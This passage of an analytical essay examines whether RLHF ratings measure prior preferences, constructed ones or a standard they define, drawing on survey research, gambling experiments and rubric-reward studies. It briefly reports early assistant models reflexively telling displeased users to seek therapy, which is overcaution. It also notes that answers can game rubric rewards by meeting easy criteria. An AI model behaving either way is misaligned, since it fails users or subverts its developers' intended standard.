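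- **Changing the question.** With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path they preferred, produced a small shift towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a follow-up with random teleports, neither new question produced a significant shift towards its intended model.

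In most conditions, the researchers also recovered a better reward function from the altered choices than from the control group's. This fits the reflective view, since participants had all learned the same point values and seem to have differed in how they used them. But the experimenters had taught them those values shortly before, so the studies show how people express a newly taught preference and leave open whether they already have one about two goldfish poems. A question about immediate outcomes may also elicit a different judgment rather than a clearer report of the same one. The evidence from the training and question studies is also weaker than the p-values suggest, because the tests compare individual choices and each group had only nine or ten people.

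A rater's beliefs about the AI can also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better only if the car drives well, so the rater's choice depends on how well they expect it to drive.

To test this, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster and one more cautious way of driving legally. The final analysis had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly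 from the people who saw no video. The researchers used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not apply to hesitant raters.

Defenders of the reflective view can account for this result by saying that everyone wanted to arrive quickly and safely, and that the videos changed only what people believed about the car. Dandekar and colleagues propose a formula that includes such beliefs. In their simulations, agents usually performed best when the simulated raters roughly knew how often the agent would make mistakes.

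But a developer often can't separate beliefs from preferences using choices alone. A rater who distrusts the car may pick the same clips as one who values caution over speed. If the car improves, the distrustful rater should start to favour faster driving, while the cautious rater may not.

### What would count against the view

Each extension makes the model easier to fit, and a good fit was already weak evidence, because even random data can fit well. In the documentation for a program that fits Thurstone's model, the psychologist William Revelle applies it to 100 random orderings and finds the fit "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". Each option wins about half of its comparisons, so the model gives all the options similar scores and correctly predicts those results.

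A better test is to look for patterns that cannot occur under the model. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 9 to 1. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* states the more general rule that the product of the choice frequencies around a cycle must be the same in both directions. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, the product is 8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate the model's assumption of transitivity, which rules out such cycles.

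A cycle in pooled data doesn't refute prior preferences. Lecture slides from Indiana University's *Random Utility Models* produce this cycle by pooling three consistent rankings: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If three raters hold these rankings, each has a clear preference, and only the assumption of a common scale fails. A cycle that persists when one rater judges the same pairs many times would be stronger evidence against prior preferences, because fixed utilities can't produce such a cycle if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

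Random error also can't reverse a preference on average. If a rater prefers A, noise can pull the share of choices for A down towards 50%, but not below it. So random error alone can't explain why a rater picks A 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under another that asks for the same judgment. A defender could say that the wording adds an error of its own, but adding such errors afterwards can explain any result. A fair test would estimate the utilities and the wording errors from some of the data, and then predict the rater's choices under a new wording. If each new wording requires new utilities, the rater probably had no single preference before the question.

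## The view that raters form their preferences while answering

On the second view, a rater who picks one of two goldfish poems usually had no ranking to report and formed one from whatever they noticed while reading. Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*. It can be sincere, but the same rater might have constructed a different one if asked in another way. The original evidence comes from political surveys and gambling experiments done decades before RLHF. A later section covers Ghafouri and colleagues' tests for similar patterns in human feedback.

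### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and repeated several policy questions each time. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if they had tossed coins. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did, so gradual changes of opinion can't explain the inconsistency. If opinions had changed gradually, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors.

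Converse proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If the random answers split evenly and 65% of people take the same side in two interviews, then 30% have an opinion, and the other 35% are half of the remaining 70%, who matched by chance. The model also implies that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. The model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

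A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion. Some of these answers disappear when people have an easy way to decline. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports an experiment in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the interviewer didn't mention "don't know" as an option, 4.7% gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer offered it. The eight-point scale that Lambert describes forces raters to lean towards one answer and gives them no way to decline.

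Random answers show that people may lack a preference, but they don't show that people construct one while answering. Construction is better supported when a person's answers follow a consistent pattern but contradict each other.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. After an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

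If choices and prices come from one set of preferences, people should set a higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students set a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. They rated their preferences as just as strong in these cases as when their answers agreed, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random mistakes could be the whole explanation. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet with probability *p*, whether they are asked to choose or to set a price, and sometimes make mistakes in either task. The results then require *p*(1 − *p*) to equal 0.295, but *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25. The value of *p* that comes closest is 0.5, which would make reversals equally common in both directions. But students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the risky one in 42.5% of cases, and did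 the opposite in only 3.1%.

A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, counts against defending prior preferences by saying that choices reveal the true ranking and prices are biased. When the risky bet's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people put a higher price on the risky bet, but their choices didn't change. When the risky bet's loss was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people chose the safe bet, but the prices didn't change. Pricing seems to have drawn attention to the prizes and choosing to the losses, which makes it hard to treat either method as neutral.

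Wording can have a similar effect even when the method stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the same outcomes described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% took the certain option. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

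### Sampling considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain unstable answers with three assumptions. Most people have reasons, which Zaller and Feldman call considerations, to favour either side of most issues. Only some of these come to mind at any moment, partly by chance, and those thought about recently are more likely to. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind.

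Suppose a rater could think of four things about the goldfish poems. Poem A is funnier (5 points) and has a surprising ending (2 points), while poem B has a better rhythm (3 points) and is more optimistic (1 point). Only two of these come to mind at a time. If the rater thinks of humour and rhythm, A wins by 5 to 3, but if the ending comes to mind instead of humour, B wins by 3 to 2. The rater can therefore give different answers while holding the same four considerations.

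Four of the six possible pairs favour A, so if all pairs are equally likely, the rater picks A 67% of the time. Suppose an earlier question mentioned rhythm, so rhythm always comes to mind along with one other consideration. Only humour outweighs rhythm, so the rater picks A 33% of the time. Random error around a fixed preference can't produce this reversal. A Bradley-Terry model would fit either situation well, but it would put A 0.69 above B in the first and 0.69 below B in the second.

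Real surveys contain effects of this kind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure was 73%. Other research they cite found such order effects mainly among people who said they had mixed feelings about an important issue.

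Zaller and Feldman tested their account on a 1987 study that interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. After answering a policy question, some participants described what had gone through their minds. Among those whose remarks all favoured one side, 87% to 96% gave the same answer in both months, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly split, 50% to 59% did, though these groups had only 7 to 11 members.

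One participant, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. People who expressed conflicting views within a single interview were hardly more likely than others to change their answer. A rater can therefore feel quite certain about a judgment they would reverse a month later.

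One of the account's predictions failed. In the poem example, the rater becomes more consistent by thinking of more considerations, picking A 50% of the time with one in mind, 75% with three, and always with all four. For the same reason, Zaller and Feldman expected more stable answers from people who discussed both sides before answering. These people's answers were no more stable overall, and those of the less informed seemed less stable. The comparison was flawed, because only the other group had an explicit option to express no interest, which removed many uninformed people from that group. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments in which explaining an attitude made it a worse guide to behaviour, perhaps because people focused on reasons that were easy to state and neglected their feelings. A developer who asks raters to justify their choices may therefore change their judgments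 without making them more reliable.

### Choosing a strategy

A second account of construction concerns how people combine what they know. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people use various methods to state a preference, and that the task affects which ones they use. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, explains the choice of method as a compromise between accuracy and effort. Someone with plenty of time might weigh every feature of every option, while someone in a hurry might compare the options only on the most important feature.

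A person choosing between the bets might compare the chances of winning, 99% against 33%, and take the safe bet. To set a price, the same person needs a dollar amount, so they might start from each prize and adjust it downwards, reducing $4 slightly to $3.80 and halving $16 to $8 because the odds are poor. The risky bet is worth only $3.94 on average, so the second adjustment is too small and the risky bet gets the higher price. The person's attitude to money or risk needn't have changed between the two tasks.

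Participants in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment described something close to this. One said he looked at the odds when choosing and at the points on offer when pricing. Another called his methods "two different models" and saw no reason to change them. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, a student chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550. His choices alone, or his prices alone, would have suggested a stable preference.

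Similarly, raters have to decide what counts as good when they score one answer at a time, but they can look for the most obvious difference when they compare two.

### What remains of the latent variable

Neither account requires us to give up latent variables. Suppose that d_k is how strongly consideration *k* favours answer A, and w_k(c) is the weight that the rater gives it in context *c*, which includes the wording, the response format and earlier questions. The rater's overall leaning is then

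D(c) = Σ w_k(c) d_k

If the weights are the same in every context, D is a single number that exists before the developer asks the question, and the model is the ordinary reflective one. If the weights vary with context, the considerations d_k may still be stable causes of the answer, but D has no single value until the developer asks. The model is then a reflective one with several latent variables, whose loadings depend on how the developer asks.

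Some of Zaller and Feldman's participants fit this description. One woman mentioned the work ethic in both interviews, along with a duty to help the needy in the first and equal opportunity in the second. Her considerations had barely changed, but her answer on job guarantees went from conservative to liberal. The teacher's case is less clear, because the answers alone don't show whether the education crisis was still a concern that didn't come to mind in June or had stopped mattering.

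Most of this evidence therefore doesn't show that people have nothing in mind before they are asked. But the weaker claim that they have considerations and no overall ranking is enough to undermine a reward model that gives each answer one score regardless of how the developer asked raters.

### The measurement-error reply

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) attributed nearly all of the instability that Converse found to vague questions rather than to any failure by the respondents. On this account, people have stable attitudes but find it hard to translate them into the answers on offer.

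A simplified calculation shows why the same data can support both men. Suppose the correlation between answers in any two of the three interviews is 0.4. If true attitudes change gradually and each answer adds independent error, the correlation between consecutive interviews is the question's reliability multiplied by the stability of attitudes over that interval. The correlation between the first and third interviews is the reliability multiplied by the stability over each of the two intervals. The reliability is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4, and the stability over each interval is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. Under this first model, attitudes don't change at all, and 60% of the variance in answers is error. Under Converse's model, if opinions and guesses are each evenly divided between the two sides, the same correlation means that 40% of people have fixed opinions and 60% are guessing. Zaller and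 Feldman offer a third reading, in which everyone has a stable mixture of considerations and draws a different sample from it each time.

Statistical corrections for error can't distinguish between these readings, because they remove random variation whatever its source. Comparing people who answer the same question is more informative. If vague wording were the main problem, it should affect most respondents to a similar degree. Converse found that people who had spontaneously shown concern about an issue gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it, so the question was clear enough for them.

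Later studies that compared people by general political knowledge had mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, used a more specific measure: whether people knew where the presidential candidates stood on each issue. They averaged answers to four economic questions, which should have removed much of the error. The correlation between Americans' averaged answers in 1972 and 1976 was 0.88 among those who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

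This is good evidence that vague questions aren't the main explanation, though it doesn't show that learning the candidates' positions makes opinions stable. People may learn the positions because they already care about the issue. It also leaves a sizeable minority whom the prior-preference view describes well. Zaller later criticised his own 1992 book for neglecting opinions that political leaders have little power to shape, such as hatred of taxes. Wording doesn't always matter either. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) found that framing changed the pattern of support in two of the four areas tested.

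### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott made a different defence. In 1979 he and David Grether had run experiments with real incentives to try to discredit the research on preference reversals, but the reversals persisted. In his *discovered preference hypothesis* of 1996, Plott accepted that people often respond impulsively to unfamiliar tasks, but argued that with practice, feedback and something at stake, they discover consistent preferences that they had all along.

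Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment met some of these conditions. Fourteen students received careful individual instructions, saw every bet three times, and played for money. Six still reversed their preference every time they chose a safe bet, and five sometimes did. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. But neither study met the most important condition in Plott's hypothesis, that people play the same bets repeatedly and learn from the results.

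The interviews after the third experiment support Plott's view more. Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out the inconsistency to 11 students and urged them to resolve it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after learning that someone could exploit their answers by repeatedly trading bets with them and taking points each time. Two refused to change anything.

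It is unclear whether the nine discovered a preference or made a new one under pressure. One test would be to give people different kinds of training. Their final ranking should be the same whichever training they receive if they are discovering a preference, but it may depend on the training if they are constructing one. In the delivery game used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training in two ways of comparing paths moved choices in two directions, which hints at construction. But those participants were learning a method the experimenters had chosen, rather than finding out what they wanted.

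Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis gives limited support to ordinary human feedback, because raters work in poor conditions for discovering a preference. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's prompt usually doesn't have to live with the chosen answer and may never see that prompt again.

### Preferences built from values and reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, applies the philosophical version of this view to AI training. It criticises the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and from reasons for acting on them, so a preference is evidence of what someone values rather than the most basic fact about it. A rater might choose an answer because it is kind, honest or clear, but the recorded choice doesn't show which of these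 mattered, and the rater might weigh them differently in another conversation.

Some values may also have no common scale. Suppose one answer to a grieving user is more honest and another is kinder, and a rater can't rank them. If the two were exactly equal, slightly improving the honest answer's style should make the rater prefer it. Often it wouldn't, which suggests that the rater's ranking is incomplete. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this, because it gives each answer a single score, and any two scores are either equal or different.

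Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A developer could accept this aim and still use ratings as evidence. Asking raters for their reasons as well as their choices would then help, but reasons can be as unstable as preferences. The teacher's reason for spending more was a crisis in education, which the teacher didn't mention a month later.

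## The view that ratings define the standard they are said to measure

If raters often have no ranking to report, a developer could stop treating their ratings as reports. On the formative view, the ratings and the rule for combining them define what counts as a good answer. Nobody seems to have defended this view of human feedback in psychometric terms, so the case for it has to come from work on rubrics, voting and the role of raters. In the rubric version of the view, the developer sets the standard by choosing criteria and weights, while in the voting version the raters set it together.

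### The rubric version

Developers usually turn a rubric into a reward with a weighted sum, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) writes in roughly this form:

R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Here s_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the criterion's weight. Criteria for unwanted behaviour have negative weights, which the sum in the denominator leaves out. This is the formative equation with the residual ζ set to zero, so the reward is a composite.

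Suppose someone asks which painkillers they can combine, and raters give two answers scores out of 10 for accuracy, tone and safety. Answer A is precise but leaves out a warning about alcohol, and it gets 9, 5 and 4. Answer B is vaguer and friendlier, includes the warning, and gets 6, 7 and 8.

| Rule | Accuracy weight | Tone weight | Safety weight | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
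| Original | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 | B |
| More weight on accuracy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | A |
| Safety dropped | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | 7.7 | 6.3 | A |

The raters' scores are the same in every row. If the weight on tone stays at 0.2, the winner changes when the weight on accuracy passes about 0.51. The developer can't learn which side of 0.51 is correct by collecting more ratings of accuracy, tone and safety. On the formative view, there is no correct side to discover, because choosing the weight is part of deciding what "better" means.

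Developers do drop attributes in this way. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images and text, raters must ignore harm and ethics when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. An answer with little detail gets 0 even if it raises a safety issue. A rater who gives it a higher score for raising the issue breaks the rule, whatever their own view of helpfulness.

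Weights can also enter without anyone writing them down. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many of the project's early models told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to training too hard for harmlessness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, so the mix of prompts had acted as a weight. Even equal weights may not count equally, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out, because an AI judge can separate good from bad answers more sharply on some criteria than on others. If meeting the accuracy criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting the tone criterion raises it only from 0.4 to 0.6, accuracy counts four times as much.

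A developer can also read the same checklist reflectively. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion like an exam question with its own difficulty, and estimates the hidden quality that best explains which criteria an answer passes. Two answers with equal points can then get different rewards. The points represent how much a criterion should count, whereas this method estimates how much it reveals about quality. An AI judge gave all the verdicts, and a single hidden quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of them.

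That doesn't show that the quality existed before the rubric. Psychiatrists face a similar puzzle with substance use disorder, which the DSM-5 manual defines by 11 criteria. A patient who meets two has the disorder, and one who meets six has a severe case. Analysts report that the criteria measure a single dimension. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* objects that if they did, they would be roughly interchangeable, and experts would have little reason to spend years debating which to include. Alternatively, the criteria may affect each other. For example, people who develop tolerance to a drug need larger doses and may spend more time obtaining them. Similarly, a longer answer may pass several unrelated criteria in a rubric at once.

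### The voting version

Suppose 55 of 100 raters want a chatbot to use a formal tone. A pollster would treat 55% as an estimate of what a larger population wants. But if the raters' job is to decide which tone the chatbot uses, the formal tone has won. The other 45 were outvoted but didn't make a mistake. The developer can still miscount, exclude people who should have had a vote, or ask a loaded question, but these are failures of procedure.

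Standard RLHF also combines the preferences of diverse raters, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes its method as opaque or flawed. A developer who saw the raters as voters would openly choose the rule for combining their preferences.

In the voting version, voters can still have prior preferences. Each ballot may be the effect of a preference held for years, so a reflective model can describe the individual judgments while a formative one describes the collective result. Constructed preferences don't defeat this version either, since an election also counts the vote of someone who decided in the booth. But the effects of wording become a political problem as well as a statistical one, because if raters would choose the formal tone under one wording and the casual tone under another, whoever writes the question decides the result.

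### Coyne's three roles for raters

Coyne asks why a developer should pay attention to raters in the first place, and gives three possible answers.

Under *extension*, raters apply the developers' standard to cases the developers have no time to judge. The developers can overrule any rating they disagree with, because the ratings are meant to reproduce the developers' view.

When ratings serve as *evidence*, raters help developers learn either a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Developers who ignored such evidence would be irrational.

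Under *authority*, raters have some right to decide. Their judgment gives the developers a reason to act even if it doesn't change what the developers believe. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has this right, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consents. Coyne argues that raters can have authority over the company even though it set up the process and supervises them, since governments also create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself.

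The choice of role affects how a developer should choose, instruct and check raters:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask, for example | How to check the ratings | Closest measurement model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the developers' own answers, or with each other | Reflective |
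| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | Reflective |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Reflective |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't expect agreement | Formative |

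Coyne doesn't use the terms "reflective" and "formative", so the last column is an interpretation. Extension is reflective because the ratings are noisy effects of a standard that the developers already hold, or at least would endorse, even though the developers define that standard. Offensiveness is mixed. Coyne thinks that a community's beliefs make up the standard, which is a formative claim, but a sample of raters only estimates those beliefs.

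The roles also match the measurement models only loosely, because the roles concern why a developer should act on a rating, while the models concern what the rating depends on. For example, a company could let the public vote on its chatbot's tone because it considers this fair, and still believe one tone is objectively better.

Coyne thinks the right role depends on the question. He recommends extension for matters of style, partly because the product belongs to the developer. He recommends authority for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Although there is a fact about who won, refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

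The roles of evidence and authority can also coexist. A jury's verdict, for example, binds people both because jurors tend to find the truth and because they were selected at random. Authority and extension can't coexist, because a developer who selects raters for agreeing with the company removes the independence that authority requires.

Published projects often leave the raters' role unclear. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when hiring raters. But they asked raters to favor helpful, truthful and harmless outputs without specifying whose idea of harm to apply. One rater could have tried to guess company policy while another used their own moral judgment, and the reward model would have been trained on ratings from both.

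Coyne's examples of authority include jury learning, a 2022 method in which the developer chooses which groups of raters determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. This gives minority groups more influence than a simple average would, but the developer keeps much of the power by picking the jury.

### What developers settle before anyone rates an answer

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that much of what "good" means is fixed before raters start work. Developers tell raters how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out the raters' disagreements or collapse them into one answer. On this account, RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines which outputs a model may produce.

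D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, and traced how the company's stated reasons for its designs changed. They found that current RLHF pipelines fall well short of established standards for surveys. The problems include which population the raters represent, whether the ratings capture the intended construct, and how developers combine and interpret them. They also assessed the pipelines as content moderation, and found norms so deeply embedded that outsiders struggle to examine them. They conclude that developers disclose too little for anyone to evaluate properly how deployed models treat people with different values.

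Selection and instructions can also create agreement that looks like a shared preference. If two raters each make the same choice as the researchers 84% of the time, and depart from it independently, they will agree with each other 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), about the rate among InstructGPT's contractors. Hiring and instructions alone could therefore explain that figure, though the contractors may well have shared preferences before OpenAI hired them.

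This supports only part of the formative view. Instructions can create a new standard, but they can also tell raters which existing quality to report, as when a doctor asks a patient about pain rather than tiredness. D'Alonzo and colleagues also criticise the pipelines for weak construct validity, which makes sense only if ratings can fail to measure what they are meant to measure.

### Does a new rubric create a new kind of quality?

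Operationalists, who think there is nothing beyond the score, have to accept that a test with different items measures something different. If a rubric defines quality, adding a criterion or rewording an instruction creates a different kind of quality. A developer then couldn't say that a new rubric is more accurate than the old one, or that two companies' helpfulness scores measure the same thing.

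People who work on rubrics don't treat them as defining quality. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a rubric a measurement instrument and applies the usual tests of whether it covers what it should. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a framework that lists eight ways rubrics fail, some of which are failures of content validity. In *PReMISE* (2026), an attacker tries to write answers that score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. If the rubric defined quality, answers that succeeded at this would be good by definition.

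A defender can reply that people revise definitions for reasons other than accuracy. A football league may change the offside rule because matches have become dull, without thinking that referees were wrong to disallow earlier goals. This reply works for the weights in the painkiller example, where a developer might decide to care more about safety. It doesn't work for the attacks in *PReMISE*, where the designers had an aim before they wrote the criterion and their wording failed to capture it. In that case the rubric is a fallible statement of a standard that already existed, although the standard belongs to the rubric's designers and not to the raters.

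In *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, Larroulet Philippi (2026) suggests a different reply, choosing each component's weight by how well it predicts one well-defined outcome. For example, a flying lemur's overall fit to its environment combines its gliding membrane, night vision and camouflage. Each could count in proportion to how well it predicts survival. The weights would rightly change if a biologist wanted to predict reproduction instead.

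For a coding assistant, the outcome might be whether the user's program works. It is harder to name an outcome for poems about goldfish, and Larroulet Philippi doubts that there is a suitable one even for socioeconomic status. The proposal also creates a problem for anyone who holds the formative view, because a score tailored to an outcome predicts that outcome and so can again be wrong.

### Can a composite score have effects?

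Total cholesterol combines HDL and LDL, which affect heart disease differently, so how a rise in the total affects someone's risk depends on which one rose. Quality scores have the same problem. Under the original weights in the painkiller example, an answer's total rises by one point if its accuracy score rises by 2.5 or its tone score rises by 5. Only the improvement in accuracy makes the user less likely to take a dangerous combination.

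Larroulet Philippi replies that a composite can be useful as a summary or a predictor without being a cause. This is a good defence of a leaderboard score but a weaker one of a reward, because training deliberately raises the score and may do so in whatever way is easiest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes how an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

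Under VanderWeele's interpretation of constructed measures, the effect of a higher score would be an average over the different ways of reaching it. Training changes how common those ways are. If high-scoring answers used to be mostly accurate ones and are now mostly friendly ones, an average calculated before training no longer applies.

A developer can reduce the problem without giving up the formative view, because the rule for combining criteria needn't be a sum. The rule could require an answer to score at least 6 for both accuracy and safety before tone counts. Answer A would then fail, whatever the weights. But this only prevents tone from making up for a serious failure. Two answers that pass can still earn the same total from different scores, and that difference can matter to the user.

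### Mistakes about facts

If most raters believed that Jacob Zuma was still president of South Africa, they would still be wrong. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) treat labels as measurements of an underlying concept. On this view, raters can agree and still be wrong, for example because they all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. After reviewing 132 publications and interviewing 10 researchers who had worked on labelling projects, they distinguish error from other problems, such as ambiguity and subjectivity, which need different remedies. They also accept that the true value may be contested or may not exist, and that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when raters state preferences.

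Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, come closer to the formative view, arguing that people construct every "ground truth" used in machine learning. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset with labels from a field guide. It classes mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and no longer shows which ones they were. "Poisonous" therefore has a stipulated meaning in the dataset, though a mushroom's effect on someone who eats it doesn't depend on its label.

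Högberg and colleagues also describe a model that researchers trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues point out that neither set of types is right in itself, and that the choice depends on what the people planning a rover landing need to distinguish. But once the planners have chosen a set, whether a landing site is covered in boulders depends on the site, not on what they decide.

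A defender of the formative view can accept all this and treat facts as inputs to the overall score. People who know the subject estimate how accurate an answer is, and the developer or the public decides how much accuracy should count. In the painkiller example, raters could be wrong to give answer A a 9 for accuracy. The 0.4 weight could be unwise or unfair, but it could be inaccurate only if the developer had chosen it to predict something.

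## Whether different ways of asking reveal a common cause

A developer can ask raters to score an answer from 1 to 7, choose between it and another answer, or say whether they would use it. If a single preference causes all these responses, anything that strengthens the preference should change every response by a predictable amount. If raters instead form a new judgment for each question, or use a different standard for each, some responses can change without the others.

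### Why a good fit is not enough

The usual evidence for a common cause is that the responses correlate as a one-factor model predicts, meaning a reflective model with a single latent variable. The coin tosses that fit a model of ability, an example from Borsboom and colleagues, are a warning against relying on this. In the Rasch model, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

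where θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person in place of one answer and a test item in place of the other. With fair coins every probability is 50%, and the model reproduces this by making θ equal to b for every person and every toss.

Data about real differences between people can mislead in the same way. *Formative and Reflective Models* (Stenner, Burdick and Stone, 2008) discusses a 1979 study that recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people, such as whether they had finished high school and whether they planned to live with their family on release. The data fitted the Rasch model fairly well overall, and the study treated the score as a measure of the ability to complete parole. But a high school diploma is hardly an effect of that ability. Stenner and colleagues argue that researchers have to change something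 and see what follows to find out which way the causation runs.

A one-factor model can also fit perfectly when the latent variable affects nothing except the indicators. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2022) describes a case in which only one indicator affects the outcome. The correlations between the indicators look the same as they would if only the latent variable affected the outcome.

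### A test that uses outside variables

The structural interpretation says that everything outside the model relates to the indicators only through the latent variable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt showed how to test this without observing the latent variable. Start with the reflective equation, x_i = λ_i η + ε_i, and let T be a treatment that researchers give to a random half of the sample. If T can affect the indicators only through η, the errors average out and

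effect of T on x_i = λ_i × (effect of T on η)

The effect on η is the same for every indicator, so dividing by the loadings gives

(effect of T on x_i) / λ_i = (effect of T on x_j) / λ_j

The same condition applies to any other variable, including a later outcome. Researchers don't need to adjust for confounders, because under the structural interpretation confounders, too, can relate to the indicators only through η.

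VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-item questionnaire that does very well on standard psychometric checks. In an earlier study of 12,998 older Americans, the most satisfied third had a 26% lower risk of dying within four years than the least satisfied third, after adjustment for health, income and many other factors. Four of the items, taken separately, were associated with reductions of 15% to 28%. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was associated with only a 2% reduction, which could easily be chance.

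With complete records for 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57.25. If the structural interpretation were true, the statistic would average 4, and the chance of a value this high would be about 1 in 90 billion. A second version of the test doesn't need the loadings, but it needs at least three groups. It checks whether the differences between the groups follow the same pattern for every item, apart from a multiplier. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided 10,362 people into four groups by whether they had died and whether they had exercised at least once a week, and this version also rejected the structural interpretation.

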